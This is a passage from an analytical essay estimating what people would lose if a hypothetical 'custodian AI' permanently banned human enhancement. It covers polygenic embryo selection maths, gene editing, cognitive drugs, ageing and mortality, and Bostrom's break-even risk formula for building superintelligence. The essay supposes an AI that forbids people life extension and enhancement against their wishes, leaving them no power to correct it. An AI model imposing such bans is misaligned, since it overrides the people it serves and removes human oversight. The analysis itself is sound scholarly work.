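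The best reply to H.F. may be that people in 2010 did not live in a world where technology had permanently stopped at its 2010 level. A patient with an incurable disease could still hope that researchers would find a cure. One commenter said that the urge to improve the conditions of life is part of human nature, and took people from picking berries to living in heated houses. H.F. later concluded that nobody could halt technology permanently, but that was a change of mind about whether a halt was feasible, not whether it was desirable.

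### What people say they want

Philosophers are divided about living for ever. *Survey Results*, from the research database PhilPapers, reports that 45 per cent of the 1,113 who answered in 2020 would choose immortality and 41 per cent would not. The question was only whether they would choose it, so some may have imagined endless youth and others endless old age, or a life they could never end. A larger share accepted human genetic engineering, which 64 per cent of 1,059 considered permissible and 19 per cent did not. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists no separate question on enhancement, and someone who approves of editing out a fatal disease may not approve of editing in a better memory. The question on uploading, which 54 per cent thought would be death, was more about survival than about what people want.

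The American public seemed less keen. In a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56 per cent of adults said they would not want to live to 120 or beyond. Jeanne Calment lived to 122, so Agar could count 120 as moderate, and most respondents turned down even that, though many may have pictured reaching it in poor health. In 2016, 66 per cent of adults did not want a brain chip to improve their thinking and 63 per cent did not want synthetic blood to make them stronger.

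Recent surveys found more enthusiasm for screening embryos with polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues surveyed more than 1,400 Americans in 2023 for *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (2024). According to Harvard Medical School, 72 per cent approved of screening in general and 11 per cent disapproved. The review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* reports that approval was 72 to 77 per cent for selecting against health conditions but only 30 to 36 per cent for selecting traits. When Furrer and colleagues showed a second group the possible harms at the start of the survey rather than the end, fewer people approved and more were unsure. In a larger survey covered by the same review, 38 per cent of 6,823 Americans said they would be more likely than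 not to screen for educational attainment if they were already having IVF and the test was free and safe.

In a 2026 *Nature Human Behaviour* study, Edmond Awad and colleagues looked for a gap between wanting such information and using it. They split 1,467 American adults into two groups. They asked 735 whether they would test embryos for four attributes, and gave the other 732 genetic information about pairs of embryos and asked them to choose. The table gives the results from the University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*.

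| Attribute | Would test for it | Fall in an embryo's chance of selection when its risk is above average |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 percentage points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 percentage points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 percentage points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 percentage points |

On average, people were more willing to test for the medical conditions. But once they had the information, they avoided low IQ and antisocial behaviour much more strongly than poor vision. A sample of 623 adults in China showed the same pattern. Awad calls this "deliberate ignorance" and says choosing not to look is different from not caring.

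The choices were hypothetical, and every risk appeared in the same clear format. Predictions of behavioural traits are much weaker in practice, so real gains from selection would be smaller. The wording also matters, because Awad and colleagues asked about avoiding low IQ, whereas earlier researchers asked about selecting for high IQ and found less support. Wanting to spare a child serious difficulty is close to wanting treatment, and is little evidence of whether people want children cleverer than anyone now alive.

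Even a reliable survey would be a better measure of demand for these technologies than of the loss from forbidding them. If an AI forbade people to live to 120, the loss would fall mainly on those outside the 56 per cent who don't want to live that long. How much weight the refusals deserve depends on which theory of wellbeing one accepts. Most respondents were also judging treatments that nobody had received.

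### Where the ban draws its line

For someone with Agar's view, the loss depends mainly on whether the AI also restricts modest enhancement and ordinary medicine. If it forbade only radical enhancement, it could still allow treatments that gave everyone a memory as good as the best human memories today, or kept most people healthy to 100. Agar would regret losing some of the external goods that radical enhancement might have brought, but a capable AI could supply many of those itself. If it forbade any improvement on a person's normal health and abilities, people would lose the enhancements he thinks are worth having. If it also stopped medicine from advancing, moderates would condemn the ban almost as strongly as transhumanists do.

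The AI would also need to know where moderate enhancement ends, and McBain complains that Agar leaves this unclear. The vagueness matters more for an AI enforcing a permanent ban than in a book, because the AI has to apply the limit to actual people. If it capped healthy life ten years too low, a generation of ten billion people would lose a total of a hundred billion healthy years.

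## How much genes and drugs could raise intelligence

How much is lost by capping human intelligence depends on how far people could otherwise have raised it. The best method on sale in 2026 is choosing among embryos, which adds a few IQ points on average. Projections for methods still in the laboratory go above a hundred points, but they rest on assumptions that nobody has tested in people.

### Choosing the best of ten embryos

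A couple having IVF usually has several embryos. The clinic takes a few cells from each, and a company reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score for intelligence. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. This doesn't alter any genes, and the couple might have had the same child by chance.

The expected gain is the product of two numbers. One is how far the best of a group tends to lie above its average, which for ten embryos is 1.54 standard deviations. The other is how widely the score's predictions spread among siblings. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. A score that explains 16 per cent of the variance in IQ has a correlation of 0.4 with it (the square root of 0.16), so across the whole population its predictions have a standard deviation of 15 × 0.4, or 6 points. Siblings vary less than strangers do. Only about half of the genetic variance lies within families,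 so we divide by the square root of 2:

1.54 × 15 × 0.4 ÷ √2 ≈ 6.5 IQ points

That is the average advantage over a randomly chosen embryo. The worst embryo tends to be as far below the average as the best is above it, so the gap between them is about twice as large, or 13 points.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the score explains 16% of variance | Gain if the score explains 50% |
|---|---|---|
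| 2 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 7.9 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 24.3 |

The gain from each extra embryo shrinks quickly, and few couples have even ten healthy ones. Some embryos have abnormal chromosomes, and others fail to implant. In *Embryo selection*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern modelled these losses for two groups of real patients, using the much weaker scores of about 2016, and got gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 points. Scores have improved a great deal since, but a couple with two usable embryos still can't gain much.

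An average gain is also a poor predictor of the gain for any one child. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a score of this accuracy identifies the more intelligent of two siblings about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

### Herasight's score and its critics

The 16 per cent figure is close to the best published result. Earlier scores explained at most 11 per cent of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people, according to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence cognitive abilities*. The embryo-screening company Herasight launched in 2025 with a predictor that offered a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points through embryo selection, Scott Alexander reported in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. The company's researchers published their evidence in April 2026 as *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive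 Ability*, in the journal *Intelligence and Cognitive Abilities*.

A genetic score may predict intelligence among strangers partly because parents with certain variants also provide homes with more money and books. That part of the prediction doesn't help a couple choose an embryo, because all their embryos would grow up in the same home. Herasight's researchers therefore compared siblings, who differ genetically only because of the random shuffling of their parents' genes.

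They kept all the siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study, out of the data they used to build the score. They then tested it on 4,642 sibling pairs of European ancestry who had taken a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. Across the whole sample, the score correlated with the test results at 0.41 and explained 16.4 per cent of the variance. Within families the effect was 0.36, or 88 per cent as strong. A smaller American sample of 736 pairs aged nine and ten gave a similar result, with a wide margin of error.

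The British test has only 13 questions, and people who take it twice often get different scores. Herasight's researchers estimated how much of the variation was noise and corrected for it, which raised the effect within families from 0.36 to 0.46. The formula above gives a gain of 5.8 points from ten embryos without the correction and 7.4 with it. The correction is reasonable, because genes affect ability, not luck on the day of the test, but the corrected gain depends on the estimate of the noise.

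All the authors work for Herasight and own shares in it, and the company paid for the research. They also kept part of their method secret because it underlies a commercial product. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the article unless they disclosed that part. The editors published it anyway, but acknowledged that outsiders couldn't verify the score's accuracy. However, Herasight's researchers also built a second score from public data, and it too performed well in comparisons between siblings.

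However, the sibling study that reported the 11 per cent figure found that differences within families accounted for most of the prediction of height and body mass, but not of cognitive traits. If the effect within families were half as strong as it is among strangers, a 16 per cent score would add about 3 points instead of 6.5. Scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the training data. In the American sample, Herasight's score kept 66 per cent of its effect among African Americans and 59 per cent among East Asian Americans.

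The geneticist Sasha Gusev is among the best-known critics of such scores. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he argues that common variants can explain at most 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families, which would limit the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 6 points. His essay does not discuss Herasight's score, but Herasight's uncorrected effect of 0.36 corresponds to about 13 per cent of the variance, just under his limit. He and Herasight differ mainly over the correction for noise and over whether 6 points is a lot.

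Gusev thinks it isn't, and points out that a person's scores on two tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average. That comparison is a little unfair, since the noise in a test averages out and a real gain would last. His better point is that education also raises IQ and needs no genetic testing. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018) and estimated that each extra year of schooling adds 1 to 5 points. A custodian AI that forbade embryo selection but ran excellent schools might leave people at least as intelligent as parents in 2026 could hope to make their children by selecting embryos.

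### The 14-point advertisement

Nucleus Genomics, the company behind the "best baby" advertisements, has promoted a much larger number, with its founder, Kian Sadeghi, saying its new models could "optimise" embryonic DNA by up to 14 IQ points, according to InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026). But Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that in the company's technical document, 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, and the advantage over an average embryo is 7.2. These figures closely match the formula, which gives a gap of 14.2 points and an advantage of 7.1 if the score explains about 19 per cent of the variance, as Nucleus says it does.

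No parent gains the whole gap, because nobody who skipped the test would deliberately pick the worst embryo, an objection Gusev has made to best-against-worst comparisons in general. Even 7.2 points may be too high. The computational biologist Lior Pachter has complained that Nucleus's calculation assumes that people don't choose partners of similar intelligence. They do, which makes their children more alike and reduces the gain from choosing among embryos. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, mentions an outside estimate of about 5 points.

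In September 2026, the American advertising industry's watchdog concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ, and recommended that the company change or drop such claims. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine thinks clinics should not offer polygenic screening yet, even for disease.

### Selecting over many generations in the laboratory

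Much larger gains would need better scores, more embryos or more rounds of selection. Shulman and Bostrom considered all three in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that predicted IQ would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos. This requires a score that explains half of the variance, about three times as much as Herasight's. The best of ten embryos would then be 11.5 points above the average, and the best of a thousand about 24.

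Selecting over several rounds avoids the diminishing returns from adding more embryos to a single batch. Technicians would pick the best of ten embryos, turn its stem cells into eggs or sperm, and combine these with sex cells from another selected embryo to make a new batch to select from. Each cycle might take six months or less, compared with more than twenty years for a human generation. Shulman and Bostrom put the gain at under 65 IQ points from five rounds and under 130 from ten. These are upper limits because each round leaves less genetic variation for the next. The child's genetic parents, and their ancestors for several generations, would be embryos that were never brought to term.

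The missing step is making human eggs and sperm from other cells, which biologists call in vitro gametogenesis. Researchers have bred healthy mice this way. In 2025, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group at Oregon Health & Science University made human eggs from skin cells, but the embryos produced from them had abnormal sets of chromosomes. A reliable method would also help ordinary embryo selection, because a couple could choose from hundreds of embryos. Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly considers it a priority for that reason, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*.

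### Editing many genes at once

Scientists might edit an embryo's genome to give it a good combination of genes, instead of waiting for one to turn up. In 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twin girls. He had edited a single gene in their embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV, and he later went to prison. Multiplex editing would change dozens or hundreds of places in the genome at once. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a hundred edits would add 20 points.

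Editing requires more knowledge than selection. A variant can help a score predict intelligence merely because people tend to inherit it with a nearby variant that affects intelligence. Changing the first variant would then achieve nothing, so editors would have to know which variants affect the brain. Repeated selection has a milder form of this problem, because each round reshuffles the DNA and separates the markers in the score from the variants that have the effect.

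In *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025), Peter Visscher and colleagues gave the first serious estimates of what multiplex editing could do. They calculated that changing a fairly small number of variants could greatly reduce a person's risk of heart disease, Alzheimer's disease or schizophrenia, and they expected the technology to be feasible within about three decades. They did not model intelligence, which would be harder to change because it depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects.

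Work on gene-edited babies is still at an early stage. KTVU Fox 2's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* (2025) covers a company founded by Lucas Harrington. Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor, told the station that Harrington would first need to edit many human embryos in dishes, check how well the edits took and watch the embryos grow for about two weeks. Anomaly, whose company sells selection rather than editing, has said that multiplex editing may be quite a few years away.

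### Far outside the human range

Projections of a hundred points or more assume that genetic effects are additive, meaning that each variant has the same effect whatever other variants a person has. This seems roughly true within the normal range. Gusev notes that simple additive models predict most traits about as well as complex machine learning. Herasight's researchers found no sign that their score predicted better or worse in richer homes, though other studies found that genes predict test results less well among the better off. If those studies are right, selection might achieve less in a world where an AI gave every child a good education.

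Chicken breeding is some evidence that additivity could hold far beyond the normal range. For *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005* (2014), Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised three strains of chicken on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 birds 4.2. Selection had raised the average weight far beyond that of any bird in the original flock, so a population's genes can produce more extreme traits than any of its current members have. But fast-growing chickens often have bad legs and weak hearts, and breeders could discard the failures, which no decent person would do with children.

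Selection for intelligence could have side effects. Gusev lists genetic correlations between IQ and other traits, including 0.21 with autism and −0.25 with conscientiousness. Such effects would usually be small after one round of selection but would accumulate over many. On Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions, a gain of 130 points is about 12 standard deviations of the genetic part of IQ. If the correlation with conscientiousness held, and nobody selected against the change, the genetic part of conscientiousness would fall by about 3 standard deviations. Some side effects could matter after a single round. Gusev estimates that choosing whichever of ten embryos has the best score for educational attainment could raise the risk of bipolar disorder by a factor of about 1.4.

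Herasight's researchers are more optimistic. They checked 20 psychological traits in American children and found that the ones with higher scores had fewer symptoms of ADHD and psychosis, and no more signs of autism. They compared children from different families, so home life may explain some of these results. Geneticists could also select for several traits together and accept a smaller gain in IQ, if they knew which side effects to look for.

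The meaning of the largest numbers is unclear. IQ tests rank people against others of their age, and only about one person in 76 billion would score 200. No tester has ever had a group of such people to compare, so "IQ 230" is a position on a curve rather than a measured ability. Someone with that IQ might understand things no human ever has, or might be extremely quick at puzzles and otherwise much like a clever person today.

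### Drugs for adults

Embryo selection does nothing for people who have already been born, but they can take stimulants. Doctors prescribe modafinil for excessive sleepiness and methylphenidate (Ritalin) for ADHD, and some healthy students and office workers take these drugs in the hope of thinking better.

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Carl Roberts and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 47 trials. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall, with larger effects on recall and sustained attention. Modafinil improved it by 0.12, and dextroamphetamine, another stimulant, had no clear effect. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (Kredlow and colleagues, 2019) put modafinil's benefit at 0.10 in people who were not sleep-deprived. An improvement of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 3 points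 on the IQ scale, but these were short-term improvements on particular laboratory tasks, not increases in intelligence.

Drugs may not help at all with harder tasks. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy adults methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo on different days. Each time, the volunteers chose among items of different values and weights, trying to pack the most value into a bag with a weight limit. On the drugs, they took longer and tried more combinations. They found the best solution about as often as on the placebo, but the average value of what they packed fell and their searches became more random. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs.

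Evolution may help explain why the drugs do so little. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Anders Sandberg advise anyone proposing an enhancement to ask why we haven't already evolved it. If slightly more of some brain chemical made people cleverer without any drawbacks, we would probably have evolved to produce it. The question is easier to answer when the drawbacks mattered only to our ancestors, as with larger brains, or when evolution had no simple way to produce the enhancement.

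An adult in 2026 who could never take these drugs would therefore lose very little. But we can infer almost nothing from this about what an adult living under a custodian AI a century later would lose. An AI with abilities far beyond ours might be able to devise treatments that rebuilt parts of an adult brain, and a permanent ban would rule those out too.

### What more intelligence does for a person

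Embryo selection complicates the counting of losses because it replaces one possible child with another, rather than making anyone more intelligent than they would otherwise have been. On a simple person-affecting view, banning it would harm no child, though it might disappoint parents. A ban on editing embryos or treating adults could harm someone, because the same person could have been more intelligent without the ban.

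People whom enhancement would have made cleverer might not have been much happier. Ruut Veenhoven and Yowon Choi reviewed 23 studies in *Does intelligence boost happiness?* (2012) and found no correlation between IQ and happiness within countries. Average happiness was higher in countries with higher average IQs, but those countries also tend to be richer and better run. *The relationship between happiness and intelligent quotient* (2013), a study of 6,870 people in England, did find that people with IQs below 100 were less happy than those with IQs in the 120s. Income, health and needing help with daily life accounted for about half of the difference. An AI that kept everyone prosperous and healthy could remove much of that half without making anyone cleverer.

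Herasight's comparison of siblings is better evidence of cause and effect because it holds the family constant. The sibling with the higher score tended to have more education, a higher income and better friendships, but was not detectably happier or more satisfied with work. The study could have missed a small effect, but this evidence gives a hedonist little reason to regret a ban on modest gains in intelligence.

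Some of the advantages of siblings with higher scores would also disappear if everyone's scores rose. A high score helps a student get one of a fixed number of university places, and if all the applicants gained 6 points, the same people would get in. D'Agostino (2026) notes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Banning such purchases would deprive those families of a head start without making the population as a whole worse off in that respect.

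### When machines do the research

The usual argument for raising intelligence is that clever people invent things that benefit everyone. Small changes in the average have large effects at the top. If the average IQ rose by 6.5 points and the spread stayed the same, nearly four times as many people would score above 145. If humans did all the science, that could mean faster cures for diseases and better solutions to many other problems.

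But if an AI did research far better than any human, it could supply these external goods, as Agar would call them, and extra human intelligence would lose most of its practical value. The same would be true in an open future with equally capable AI, so people would miss few discoveries because of the ban. They might still be less able to check what the AI told them. Cleverer citizens could follow its reasoning further and notice more of its mistakes. That would be valuable if they had the power to correct those mistakes, but under a custodian AI they don't.

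People would mainly lose understanding, which an AI can't have on their behalf. A woman who has wondered since childhood why the universe contains more matter than antimatter wants to see why the answer is true, and learning that a machine has worked it out won't satisfy her curiosity. Those who think knowledge is part of a good life will think she is worse off if she can never understand the answer, even if the discovery has already given her cheap energy and a longer healthy old age. Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that as machines take over more of the world, people find it harder to understand, and he treats this as a threat to human flourishing.

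The AI could reduce the loss by teaching. It could spend years explaining a theory to anyone interested, with better examples than any professor has found, and many people would come to understand far more than they do now without any change to their brains. If enhancement offered only 6 points, patient teaching might easily make up for the loss. But it could not make up for an enhancement that let people hold in mind a proof with ten thousand interlocking parts, because simplifying the proof for an unmodified human would eventually mean leaving out something essential to it.

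## How many years of life are lost if ageing is not ended

Good teaching could make up for some of the intelligence that people would be denied under the ban, but good medicine could not do the same for ageing. Growing old raises the risk of many fatal diseases at once, so an old person cured of one usually dies of another within a few years.

### How the risk of death grows

In 1825, the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz discovered that an adult's risk of dying rises exponentially with age. It doubles about every eight years, according to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* (2019). The death rate at age *t* is roughly

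*m*(*t*) = *α* × *e*<sup>*βt*</sup>

where *α* sets the overall level of risk and *β* sets how fast it grows. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* (2025) gives values of 0.000058 and 0.085 for American men in the 2010s. On those figures, a man's risk of dying within a year is about 0.17 per cent at 40, 0.95 per cent at 60 and 5 per cent at 80.

Halving everybody's death rate would therefore offset only one doubling of the risk. A man of 60 would have the risk that a man of 52 has now, and by 68 he would have the present risk at 60. Curing a single disease would achieve even less. Ending all deaths from cancer in Japan in 1995 would have added 3.84 years to men's life expectancy and 2.76 to women's, according to *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy*. In one Chinese prefecture in 2020, eliminating heart disease would have added 2.77 years,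 the most of any single cause of death, according to *Analysis of death causes of residents in poverty-stricken Areas in 2020*.

We can use the American figures to work out how much longer a man of 40 would live, on average, after various changes.

| Change | Average further years of life |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| A cure for a disease that causes a quarter of deaths at every age | 43 |
| Death rates halved at every age | 48 |
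| Death rates cut by nine-tenths at every age | 66 |
| Ageing slowed to half speed | 65 |
| Ageing stopped at 40 | 575 |
| The risk of a healthy 20-year-old, permanently | 1,400 |
| Half the risk of a healthy 20-year-old, permanently | 2,800 |

Slowing ageing by half would add about as many years to the average life as preventing nine-tenths of deaths at every age. A custodian AI that allowed only ordinary medicine might eventually prevent that many deaths, and people living under it would then reach about 106 on average.

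The 1,400 years come from dividing one by a young adult's yearly risk of death. In developed countries, between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent of healthy people in their early twenties die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If the risk stayed at 0.07 per cent for life, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007), and half would die within 970 years. Gustafsson and Kosonen's lower figure of 770 years corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.13 per cent.

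Greater safety adds far more years to the lives of people who do not age. Halving the death rate would give an ordinary man of 40 about eight more years, but it would give a man whose risk of death stayed at that of a 20-year-old about 1,400 more. So if people would be equally safe with or without the ban, the better the AI is at preventing accidents and violence, the more years of life the ban takes from them.

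### Bostrom's calculation

The 1,400-year figure is central to Bostrom's (2026) working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which asks whether people now alive would gain from building superintelligence soon, even if it might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, at a rate of 170,000 people a day. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation.

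In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, the launch raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true whenever *x* is below 97 per cent.

The general version of the condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> × *m*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (*q*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>0</sub>)

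Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is a person's yearly risk of dying without superintelligence, and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the risk after a successful launch. Similarly, *q*<sub>0</sub> is how good a year of life is without superintelligence, and *q*<sub>1</sub> is how good it is with it. When the yearly risk is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by the risk, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years make *m*<sub>0</sub> 1/40 and *m*<sub>1</sub> 1/1,400. If a year of life is equally good either way, the two *q*s cancel and the break-even risk is again 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, *m*<sub>1</sub> would be 1/60 and the break-even risk would be 33 per cent. Bostrom suggests that the gain might be this small if ageing itself remained untreated.

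### Applying the formula to a ban

Bostrom does not consider an AI that forbids life extension, but we can apply his formula to one. If people went on dying at the present rate and their lives were no better, *m*<sub>1</sub> would equal *m*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> would equal *q*<sub>0</sub>. The break-even risk would then be zero, so people now alive would have no reason to accept any danger to live under such an AI. If the AI made each year of life twice as good, the break-even risk would be 50 per cent. We added the first row of the table below, and the other two are Bostrom's.

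| Average further years after launch | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (no life extension) | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

A custodian AI that let ordinary medicine improve would belong in the 60-year row. Someone could therefore have good reason to take a risk for the barred future, but mostly because life in it would be more pleasant.

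On a scale where extinction today is 0 and living 1,400 more years is 100, living 40 more years is about 3 and living 60 more is about 4. The ban would therefore remove about 96 or 97 per cent of the years that people now alive could have had. If eight billion people each lost 1,360 years, together they would lose about 11 trillion. On the total view, the loss would be much smaller if longer lives only replaced new ones.

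These figures assume that in the open future everyone gets the treatment at once. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doubted that everyone would get it, and asked whether the risk would still be worth taking if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived to 1,400. That would raise humanity's average life expectancy by less than five hours, so a ban on life extension would take almost nothing from most people. If the treatment were delayed, about 62 million people would die during each year of delay at the present death rate.

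Bostrom also told the commenters that he picked the 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily". The figure may be too low, since it doesn't account for a safer world or the possibility of backup copies of minds. But a higher figure would hardly change the proportion of life lost, because 40 years is a small part of 1,400 and an even smaller part of 14,000.

How much people care about distant years makes a bigger difference. Bostrom's later models allow for people who value a year of life less the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today, and the break-even risk falls from 97 to 44 per cent. The models also allow for diminishing returns to extra years of life, since few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. With a rate of diminishing returns taken from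 health economics and no discounting, the break-even risk falls only to about 93 per cent.

Discounting future years is a doubtful way to measure what people would lose under the ban. A woman of 30 may care little about what happens to her at 400, but if she reached 400, she would presumably care about the year ahead as much as she does at 30.

### Objections to the calculation

In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk can also be read as the expected fraction of the population that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. A commenter pointed out that the formula would then favour killing 97 per cent of people to give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each, because the average would be 42 years, more than the 40 people would otherwise have left. The commenter considered this plainly horrible, and argued that Bostrom's gamble, in which everyone might die, is even worse for anyone who cares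 at all about the future, because the surviving 3 per cent could have descendants.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, and that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. His reply is fair, but it means that nobody should use the formula to decide what risks to impose on others. The objection is much weaker against the estimate of the loss from the ban, because letting people live longer would not require killing anyone.

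The same commenter also tested what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait before launching in Bostrom's model is about eight months. Accepting the sacrifice extends the wait to 11 years, and people now alive could still expect about 1,000 years each. Bostrom's case for hurrying therefore depends heavily on leaving future people out of the calculation.

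In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's arithmetic and also complains that Bostrom considers how well people's lives go for them but mostly ignores what they want, including what they want for future generations. If people were asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects that most would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He also suspects that limiting the analysis to people now alive gives Bostrom a way to disown its conclusions.

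Bostrom has defended the common philosophical practice of working out what follows from a moral view without endorsing it, and he says the paper does not support any particular policy. Häggström has the stronger argument on consent. But people can refuse to bet their lives on a treatment and still want it very much, so his objection does little to show that they would lose nothing if an AI withheld a safe treatment.

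A third complaint is that most people do not value very long lives. It comes from a reader who has been a transhumanist since the 1980s and wrote *Requiem for the hopes of a pre-AI world*. This reader thinks societies would give life extension some priority if ordinary people wanted it, and asked how the trade-off looks to someone who gives it "basically zero value". For such a person, the extra years drop out of the formula, the break-even risk depends only on how much better life becomes, and the ban on life extension is no loss.

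Bostrom discusses the view that a life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years. He suspects that people who find this view attractive are thinking of the frailty and loneliness that now come with old age. Low demand for longer lives is weak evidence that the extra years would not be good, because people seldom campaign for something they think is impossible.

### Whether medicine could end ageing

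In a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued that radical life extension is implausible this century. They define this as life expectancy rising by about 0.3 years every year, which is far less than an end to ageing. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* summarises their finding that gains have slowed markedly since 1990 in the United States, Hong Kong and eight countries with very high life expectancy. On average, only 5.1 per cent of girls and 1.8 per cent of boys born there now can expect to reach 100. For life expectancy to reach 110, medicine would have to eliminate most of today's major causes of death. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that about 6 per cent of Japanese women would live to 150 if gains had continued at their earlier, faster pace.

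Other researchers have found a similar slowdown. In the longest-lived populations, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year from 1900 to 1938. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (2025) predicts gains 37 to 52 per cent smaller for people born between 1939 and 2000. But forecasters have been too pessimistic before. According to *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026), many people in the 1960s thought death rates could hardly fall further, just before great advances against heart disease.

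Olshansky's critics mostly accept his data but object to the word "implausible". Aubrey de Grey, who leads a foundation that works on ending ageing, complains that the paper gives no reason to think a breakthrough against ageing is unlikely. The biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to reach 150 had already been born. He says the findings don't affect the bet, because both men always agreed that reaching 150 would take such a breakthrough. Olshansky and his colleagues write that the limits they describe "are not brick walls". Their results are good evidence of how long people can live if nobody treats ageing, but much weaker evidence of how long people could live if treatment were allowed.

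Biologists have already extended the lives of some animals. Silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, and resetting the chemical marks that control genes has lengthened the remaining lives of old animals, as *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) explains. Extending human lives may be much harder. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), whose authors include a specialist in cancer cell biology, expresses doubt that anyone can hold back ageing throughout a body as complex as a human's without serious side effects.

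Human trials of rejuvenation began in 2026. In *World-first*, Ledford (2026) reported in June that doctors had treated the first participant in a trial of cellular reprogramming, which aims to return old cells to a younger state. The therapy, ER-100, from the Boston company Life Biosciences, builds on Shinya Yamanaka's discovery that four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one. Fully reprogrammed cells can form tumours, so ER-100 leaves out the gene most closely linked to cancer and uses the other three to reprogram cells only partly. Doctors inject it into the eye, and the patient takes an antibiotic every day for eight weeks to switch the genes on.

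In October, the company presented results from three patients with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Two showed early signs of better vision and none had serious side effects, according to the Chinese news service 红星新闻 in *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (2026). The next group will get three times the dose. Park (2026) is right to say only "may" in the title *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, because with so few patients the improvement could be chance. Even a clear success would restore only one tissue in the eye, and ageing of the eye doesn't kill people.

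AI has contributed to this work, but there is no sign yet that it has lengthened anyone's life. Researchers used it to design rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from proteins, gave younger readings in a trial of the drug. Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, notes that it is difficult to tell an effect on ageing from an effect on the disease. If a patient's lungs improve, the rest of their body may look younger simply because they are less ill. A trial in healthy people would be more informative, but researchers might have to wait decades to see whether the participants lived longer. Bostrom expects slow trials to delay any large fall in death rates even when AI is close to superintelligence.

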